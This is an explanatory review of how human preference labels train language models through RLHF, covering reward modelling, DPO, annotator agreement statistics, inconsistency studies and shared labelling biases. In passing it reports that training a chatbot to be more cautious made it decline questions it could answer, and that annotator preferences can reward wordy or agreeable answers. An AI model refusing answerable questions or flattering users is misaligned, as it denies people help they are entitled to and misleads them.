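# The reliability of human preference data in RLHF

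## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of which answers are better. After its first training, on a very large body of writing, a language model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers use RLHF, among other methods, to turn it into an assistant. They ask people to compare answers to the same prompt, fit a second model that predicts which answer people will choose, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly with the second one. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the comparisons serve as a proxy because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Much therefore depends on whether people compare answers consistently and whether the answer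 they prefer is also the true one.

When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, it warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. First, reinforcement learning (RL) had no source of truth, because a model of human preferences scored the answers and nothing in the process checked them against the facts. Second, training the chatbot to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Third, the example answers that people wrote for it to imitate were misleading, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while human writers draw on what they know themselves. A model that imitates confident statements of facts it never learned is learning to state things it doesn't know. OpenAI also attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to its trainers, who preferred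 longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

Since 2022, developers have found sources of truth for some tasks, especially mathematics and programming. The score for many other answers still comes from preferences.

### From a prompt to a label

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as its sibling model InstructGPT, apart from small changes in how it collected the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes those methods in detail. The team built InstructGPT from GPT-3, an earlier text predictor. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, who first wrote example answers. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, and the later stages of training started from the resulting model.

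Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields one preference label, which records which of the two answers the annotator preferred for that prompt. For ChatGPT, the trainers ranked alternative versions of a single message taken from a conversation with the chatbot.

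Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Lambert points out in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that people can often tell which of two poems is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. The format of the question affects the data. Anthropic's early annotators marked their choice on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, which forced them to lean one way, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. Almost everyone then reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so slight and strong preferences usually end up with the same label.

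### From labels to a score

The reward model learns from these labels to score any answer, including answers that no person has read. In InstructGPT, it was a language model with its last layer replaced so that it produced a single score. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), while the largest policy, the model trained using these scores, had 175 billion.

To get from pairs to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

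P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so it predicts that 73% of annotators prefer A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Gaps add up, so if 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the reward model must predict that 88% prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared those two. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

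The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and scores on different prompts can't be compared using the labels alone.

The reward model is fitted by choosing scores that make the observed labels likely. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score for an answer. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. If a pair is labeled many times and 73% of the labels favor A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than B, so training moves the scores toward a gap that reproduces the split among annotators.

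Such splits are rarely visible, however. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. A single label records which response won but not what share of people would prefer it, and training on that label alone would keep widening the gap between the two responses' scores. The reward model has to estimate the split from labels on similar pairs. Its 73% is an estimate of how people would choose if many were asked, and it can mean either that about a quarter of them firmly prefer B or that everyone is slightly unsure.

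### Training against the score

In the last stage the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. The standard objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π produces, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over the answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the expression penalizes this divergence.

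*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this drift penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so its scores become unreliable when the policy's answers are very different. Without the penalty, the policy may also lose variety and collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty does not directly encourage truth, because the policy can produce a falsehood that was already likely under the starting model without drifting from that model.

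How hard the training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers depends on β, with smaller values pushing harder. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the starting model gave the two answers with a score gap of 1 equally often, then with β = 1 the optimal policy gives A 2.7 times as often as B, a ratio of 73 to 27, which matches the split among annotators. With β = 0.1 the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000 to one, so the chatbot almost never gives the answer the minority preferred, even though the labels are the same. Real training only approximates this optimum, but strong optimisation still turns a modest majority into near-certainty, whether or not the majority is right.

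Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, inverts this relation and replaces an answer's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy being trained and its probability under the original model. Developers can then train the policy directly on the preference labels, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or RL. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry model and the same kind of label, so unreliable labels affect it too.

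### What the pipeline takes for granted

Training on human comparisons assumes that people have a preference about the answers, that the labelling task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) state these assumptions explicitly in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

Turning human comparisons into a training signal can fail at three separate points. An annotator who has to rate a routine greeting may have no preference but must still enter one. When annotators do have a preference, the question may not measure it. Asked which answer is more "helpful", one person looks for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on, so the labels mix three different measurements. Pooling labels works when annotators disagree because of random error, since the errors cancel out,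 but it works badly when they hold different values, because the average may not match anyone's view.

Ghafouri and colleagues think that many tasks satisfy the assumptions well enough, especially where one answer is clearly better, and that the trouble lies with ambiguous or value-laden judgements. Lambert is more critical. The usual justification for giving every answer a single score is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms, such as never being circular, acts as if maximising one numerical utility. In Lambert's view, essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences shift during labelling, change with the framing and have many dimensions. Ghafouri and colleagues' view seems the better guide for everyday tasks, since an annotator hardly needs a perfect utility function to choose between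 a competent summary and a garbled one. The failure of the axioms matters more where the answers are close or the values contested.

### Preferred is not correct, and annotators are not users

Even if all three assumptions held perfectly, the reward model would predict exactly what annotators prefer, which may not be the correct response. An annotator who cannot tell a true date from a false one would still favour the response with the false date if it were better written. The labels reflect correctness only to the extent that annotators can recognise it and choose to prioritise it.

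The instructions for InstructGPT's annotators changed during the project. When labelling training data, they prioritised helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team really cared about. The full training pipeline, which also included example answers, made the model more truthful. On tasks where the prompt supplied all the information needed, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Annotators can check answers to such tasks against the prompt, but most versions of InstructGPT also improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's statements about the world are true. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful, but its objective doesn't guarantee this. The team had also told annotators to reward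 humility about uncertain matters, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions.

The people who judge a model's answers usually didn't write the prompts. InstructGPT's annotators were paid contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They saw a customer's prompt without knowing where the answer would be used, and had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model followed the preferences of these contractors, and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, rather than "human values" at large. They also tested whether contractors who had not produced any of the training data would prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3. These contractors did so at about the same rate as the original group, which is somewhat reassuring, but they came from the same vendors.

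Users of a deployed chatbot also provide data, and they know what they wanted, though they may be no better able to spot an error. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings, separately from data that the company and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals.

### Preference training in 2026

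Developers now do more after pretraining than the three-stage pipeline. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. By 2024, open recipes started with training on example answers, followed by DPO and then RL with verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check such as a unit test or a known answer. Closed recipes used many stages of RLHF. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale RL on reasoning tasks central to its R1 model. In 2026, developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

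Some developers drop preference data altogether when responses can be checked automatically. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers did so because every RL prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, which let them avoid a reward model whose noise could obscure the signal. OpenAI's 2022 complaint about the lack of a source of truth no longer applies to such tasks. But no automatic check exists for tasks like writing a letter of condolence, so general-purpose chatbots tend to combine methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using automatic verifiers for some prompts and a reward model trained on preference pairs for the rest.

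Training can also draw on written principles. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic aims its later training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and it still engages crowd workers for "preference selection". It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the principles and the human preferences each contribute. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF for alignment and disclose little about the process.

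The human labels may also be several steps removed from the model being trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, includes an RLHF stage that collected no new human judgements and took its scores from a reward model released by others. It excluded prompts with complex instructions from that stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer had followed them, and it warns that a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

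## How consistent preference labels are, and what they measure

Researchers can test a preference label by collecting it again. If a second annotator compares the same two answers, the result shows how much people agree, which is called inter-rater reliability. If the same annotator compares them again a week later, the result shows whether that person's preference is stable. Neither test shows whether the label is valid, meaning that it measures what the developer wanted to measure, such as helpfulness or accuracy.

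### How researchers measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators make the same choice. It overstates reliability, because two people who choose at random will also agree some of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, puts the chance rate for two-way comparisons at 50%, which holds when annotators pick each option about equally often. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

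kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. If two annotators agree on 73% of balanced two-way choices, where chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

The correction for chance agreement is larger when annotators choose one label much more often than the other. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of answers as harmless. They would agree on 82% of answers by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. For scales with several steps, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

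Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing ratings and with ordered scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings and is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the answers. If the ICC is 0.27, 27% of the variation comes from the answers and the rest from differences between the raters and random error.

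These statistics can't be used to tell why people disagree, because different situations can produce the same 73% agreement. Every comparison might be equally hard, with each annotator independently picking the better answer 84% of the time. In that case, a majority vote of several annotators would usually be right. Or 46% of the comparisons might be so clear that everyone agrees, while people choose at random on the rest, where extra votes would be random too. It is also possible that nobody is making mistakes, and that 84% of people want one kind of answer and 16% want another. A majority vote would then leave out the minority's preference.

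### How often annotators agree

Annotators in the early RLHF projects agreed on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. The project's researchers did not do much better. They agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest. Their agreement reached about 95% only on comparisons they had discussed.

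For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group that did not. They considered these rates quite high for such a complex task. With balanced choices, the rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55.

Anthropic judged its own early data more harshly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, which would be a kappa of about 0.26. Anthropic chose the crowdworkers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, which was easy to assess, and did not screen them for agreement. The 63% figure does not mean that Anthropic's annotators were worse than OpenAI's, because Anthropic measured agreement between crowdworkers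 and researchers, while Ouyang and colleagues measured it among contractors who had the same instructions.

Later studies found similar levels of agreement, with large differences between tasks. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels per comparison from native English speakers with degrees and near-perfect approval ratings on their recruitment platform. These annotators agreed 67% of the time on average, with rates from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 types of task. The students who labelled data for *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. *Aya Model* (2024) reports an average agreement of 67.4% and an average kappa of 0.38 for repeated comparisons in five languages. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored 900 answers, and the alpha between each person's scores and the average of the others' was only 0.32.

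These rates have not obviously improved since 2020. This may be because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, rather than because annotators have become less careful.

### What annotators disagree about

Developers usually treat disagreement between annotators as random error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied these disagreements in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual labels from two datasets that had previously been released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, and three to five annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5.

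Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, even with cases where everyone's preference was slight excluded. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, some annotators thought one answer was significantly better while others thought the other was.

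The team read 100 disagreements from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three members then classified another 50 disagreements from each dataset. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
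| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, because people often differ over how much detail they want. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes. If so, collecting more labels will not remove it, and a single score for each answer omits real differences in what people prefer.

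The percentages are rough, since the samples were small and the three classifiers agreed with each other at a kappa of just under 0.6. In up to a quarter of the disagreements, one annotator may have missed a mistake that another saw, or cared less about it. These cases matter more than disagreements about formatting if preference labels are meant to reward true answers.

Disagreement between annotators also doesn't prove that their tastes differ. Two annotators may choose differently between a long answer and a short one even if neither has a stable preference about length. Checking whether their preferences are stable requires asking the same person to compare the answers twice.

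### Asking the same person again

Survey researchers have worried since 1964 that some answers may not express real opinions. That year, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this concern to RLHF, arguing that developers should find out whether a label expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other labels.

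One classification divides preference labels into four categories, each with its own remedy. A non-attitude is a label from someone with no preference, and developers should drop it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is a judgement that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording or context can alter it. Developers should ask better questions and treat these labels with caution. A measurement artifact results from a confusing task or careless reading, which developers should address by fixing the task or screening the annotators. A genuine preference reflects the person's own tastes or values, even if these are not fully settled, and is the only category that calls for methods that preserve differences between people.

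#### Repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, for annotators who had scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. They found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average gap was 35 points. They classed 25 of these cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

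One person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. An answer that only repeated the user's question received 47 and 1 from the same person.

The 57% comes from a search that picked out only large inconsistencies and left out anyone who scored an answer the same way twice, so it can't be used to estimate how many preference labels reflect no real preference. The researchers also classified the cases themselves, partly by whether a stable preference about the content was plausible. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so all 18 generic exchanges counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. A distracted annotator could have given the same scores. Ghafouri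 and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that they cannot observe what annotators were thinking. The 44 cases still show that some people give very different scores to identical text.

It is hard to say how often annotators score similar prompts inconsistently. According to the paper, the median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. But similar prompts can receive different answers, which may deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main PRISM count, 70 had identical prompts and different answers. The paper's overall inconsistency rate for PRISM also varies, from 19.9% of 683 pairs in the main text to 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in an appendix.

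#### The wording test

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of English-language prompts from 0 to 100. Because the annotators rated prompts rather than answers, the test concerns harm judgements and bears only indirectly on preference labels. The team identified three pairs of prompts that, in their judgement, made the same request in different words. In 281 cases one person had rated both versions, and in 16.7% of those cases the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

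Whether such swings damage the training signal depends on whether they cancel out, and the pairs differed. For two prompts about reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses, 22% of annotators moved by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3 because people moved in both directions. For the reactor prompts, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, and more ratings of the same kind would not have removed that difference. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is typical. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader might reasonably find a request to maximise a reactor's power output less sinister than one to ignore its alarms.

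#### The harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. To measure consistency without repeated ratings, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. Annotators with a low ratio counted as consistent, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half.

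This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a theme contains both mild and severe prompts, an annotator who carefully tells them apart will give varied ratings and may count as inconsistent. In an appendix's simulations of five-annotator panels, panels drawn from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts reached by panels drawn from everyone, but panels drawn from the less consistent half also reversed 11. Part of the effect may therefore come from any change of panel. The finding that the two halves differ in severity seems more reliable, and it means that a developer who filters annotators by this measure will also make the labels stricter.

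#### Their replies to objections

The inconsistencies may arise simply because annotators were not paying attention, in which case better screening would solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. This only partly rules out inattention, since someone can pass a check and still skim the next item.

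Statistical models of noisy labels could absorb the inconsistencies, but they would still treat a missing preference and a wording effect as one kind of noise, although the remedies differ. Repeating questions adds little to the cost of labeling. At $0.50 per label, adding 500 repeats to a job of 10,000 labels would raise the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody yet knows how common these failures are across RLHF datasets or how much they affect the trained model. It is also unknown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

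### Changing the question

The format of the question can also change a person's judgement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. The students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, saw both answers together and chose one or neither. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

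The students were about equally reliable in both formats, though many developers prefer comparisons because they believe people make them more reliably. Two students agreed with a kappa of 0.40 when they chose a winner directly, and 0.38 when the researchers derived the winner from separate scores. But the same student gave the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed on direct choices (59%).

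Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in about 12% of cases. Students mostly disagreed with each other on different comparisons in each format, so few pairs were inherently ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the two formats measure related but different things. That may be right, but the students never repeated the same format, so some of the mismatch may come from students who would have changed their minds even if the format had stayed the same.

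To test how much the choice of annotator matters, the study also compared students with language models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The models' labels differed from the students' by more than the students' labels differed between formats. This result provides little evidence about the much larger models that developers now use as judges, and none about how groups of people differ.

### When the annotators are experts

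*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings from experts rather than students or crowdworkers. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. The models were GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

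The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. By a common guideline, anything under 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, which counts as fair. The lowest ICC was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, so the psychiatrists agreed less than they would by chance.

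Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous subjects. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those on self-harm, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. Scores for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations deviated slightly more than those for suicide, at 0.602.

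#### Why they call it principled

The experts' disagreements fell in one direction, whereas random errors should fall in both. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. Of the answers that Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave 96% a 2.

In interviews after the rating, the experts explained their scores. Expert C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, reasoning that the chatbot cannot know how isolated the user is or whom else they can consult. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More broadly, Expert A looked first for direct harm, Expert B asked whether the person would keep seeking help, and Expert C stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues regard all three as legitimate approaches to psychiatry, and warn that an average of their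 scores matches nobody's clinical judgement.

This is convincing for the boundaries factor, because careless rating would not produce the same score 332 times. It is less convincing for the other factors, because the psychiatrists explained their ratings only after they had finished, and people can give coherent reasons for inconsistent choices. The paper also cites Expert C's high scores for potential harm as a sign of one strict outlook, but it describes the harm scale in two conflicting ways, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another.

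The summarisation researchers reached 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed, but Jafari and colleagues suspect that longer discussion among the psychiatrists would mostly have produced conformity. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues that sound labelling methods can reduce the noise in disagreement and keep the part worth learning from. On boundaries, a narrower question, such as whether an answer states that it comes from an AI, would probably have produced immediate agreement because any two psychiatrists can check it, though they would still have had to decide whether an answer should state this.

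#### What three raters can show

Three psychiatrists are enough to show that qualified experts with shared instructions can disagree this much. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The panel is too small to show how psychiatrists in general divide, or whether a given view belongs to a school of thought or to one person. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so we don't know how consistently they would rate the same answer.

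The results apply only partly to preference labels, because the ICC that the team used counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. A psychiatrist who scores every answer half a point lower than a colleague would still prefer the same answer in any pair. The three experts might therefore have agreed more often if they had compared answers directly, though probably not on boundaries, where Expert C saw almost no difference between answers.

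### What annotators believe about the model

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that labels depend not just on the answers being compared but also on what annotators think the system can do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a skilled driver but much worse for a clumsy one. An annotator who overestimates the car's skill will prefer the cliff road, and training on that label may cause the car to drive off the cliff.

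Researchers showed one group of people a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

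The evidence is only suggestive. The analysis kept 46 participants per group from an original 259, and it used only the answers in which they reported extreme confidence. The experiment also involved no chatbots. An annotator who trusts a chatbot's medical knowledge might similarly prefer an answer that gives a specific dose to one that advises asking a pharmacist, but the study did not test this. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of the system's current behaviour before they start. If a developer showed them only the system's successes, they could all form the same false impression, and their labels might then agree very well.

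### Why agreement does not prove validity

Agreement statistics reveal errors that differ between annotators, but shared errors count as agreement. If two annotators miss the same false date and choose the same wrong answer, their kappa goes up. The same happens if both favor agreeable answers.

Efforts to raise agreement can make this worse. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) warn that high agreement is "insufficient to ensure validity or reproducibility". Researchers who want higher agreement tend to write more specific guidelines, and Lee and colleagues hypothesise that labels from groups using different guidelines will then diverge. Each group could be highly consistent while measuring something different. Asking annotators the same questions again would not reveal this either, because someone who always reads "helpful" in the same unintended way will answer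 consistently.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that checks based on agreement could miss bias caused by working conditions. Annotators often work for the same contractor, on the same schedule, with the same distressing material. If strain changes what they prefer, for example by making them favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation, it may shift many people's labels in the same direction.

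If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points in those labels, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the score gap between the two answers. Separately, if annotators who work together make correlated judgements, their labels provide less information than the size of the workforce suggests. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent annotators.

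These numbers are illustrations, and the proposal has no data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take their evidence of strain mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and note that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. They make five predictions and propose a pilot study on public models. The pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but it could not show whether that style comes from the annotators. Researchers would need companies' records of who labelled what and under which conditions, or a controlled experiment, to show that.

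The proposal does identify a weakness in how developers check reward models. They usually set aside some of the preference labels and test whether the reward model predicts them. If the same annotators produced the training labels and the test labels under the same conditions, a reward model that has learned the annotators' shared error will pass the test.

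## How far a reward model fitted to such labels can be trusted

Enough labels can average out random errors, but not errors that most annotators share or differences in what people value. Training a language model against the reward model also favours answers that the reward model overrates.

### Random errors in the labels

Suppose annotators record the wrong choice a fraction ε of the time, whatever the answers are. If a share p of error-free labels would favour answer A, the share that actually favours it is

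(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

Labelling errors pull every split towards 50% but never reverse it while the error rate, ε, is below 0.5. A 73% majority shrinks to 64% when ε is 0.2 and to 55% when ε is 0.4. Smaller majorities take more labels to detect, so a developer needs roughly 3 times as many labels as with error-free labelling when ε is 0.2, 25 times as many when it is 0.4 and 100 times as many when it is 0.45.

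Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much such errors harm the trained model. Nobody knows people's true preferences exactly, so they used a reward model with 11 billion parameters, known as a gold reward model, in place of people and treated its ranking as correct. A policy with 770 million parameters generated eight answers to each prompt, either summaries of Reddit posts or replies in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, and the team grouped them into four pairs. They had the gold model label the pairs with a chosen share of errors, then trained the policy on those labels with DPO. Finally, they calculated a win rate, which is how often the gold model ranked the trained policy's answer above the starting model's.

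Adding 10 percentage points of label noise lowered the trained policy's win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the policy still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels were random, it was slightly worse than the starting model.

Ordinary human data probably falls on the flatter part of this curve. If errors were independent and every comparison equally hard, 73% agreement would mean about 16% noise. The published estimates collected by Gao, Alon and Metzler are higher, mostly 20% to 40%, but they include any departure from a reference label, even differences in taste.

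A stronger drift penalty did not help and sometimes hurt. Discarding pairs with a small score gap helped when the errors were mainly on close pairs, but not when they were spread equally across all pairs. This filter used score gaps from the gold model, so developers could not copy it directly. The policy was also tiny by current standards. More importantly, none of the simulated errors consistently favoured one kind of answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about annotators who share a bias.

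### When annotators want different things

An error-free label can also be misleading. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit for 60% of users and worse by 10 units for the other 40%. On average, A is worse by 3.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10). If each user picks the answer that suits them better, 60% of the labels favour A, and the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The labels and the fitted gap would be the same if A were worse by 1,000 units for the 40% instead of 10. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the optimal policy would give A about 58 times as often as B, assuming the starting model gave them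 equally often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

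With more than two answers, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average share of labels an answer wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the higher score even though most people prefer A. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer asked annotators to compare.

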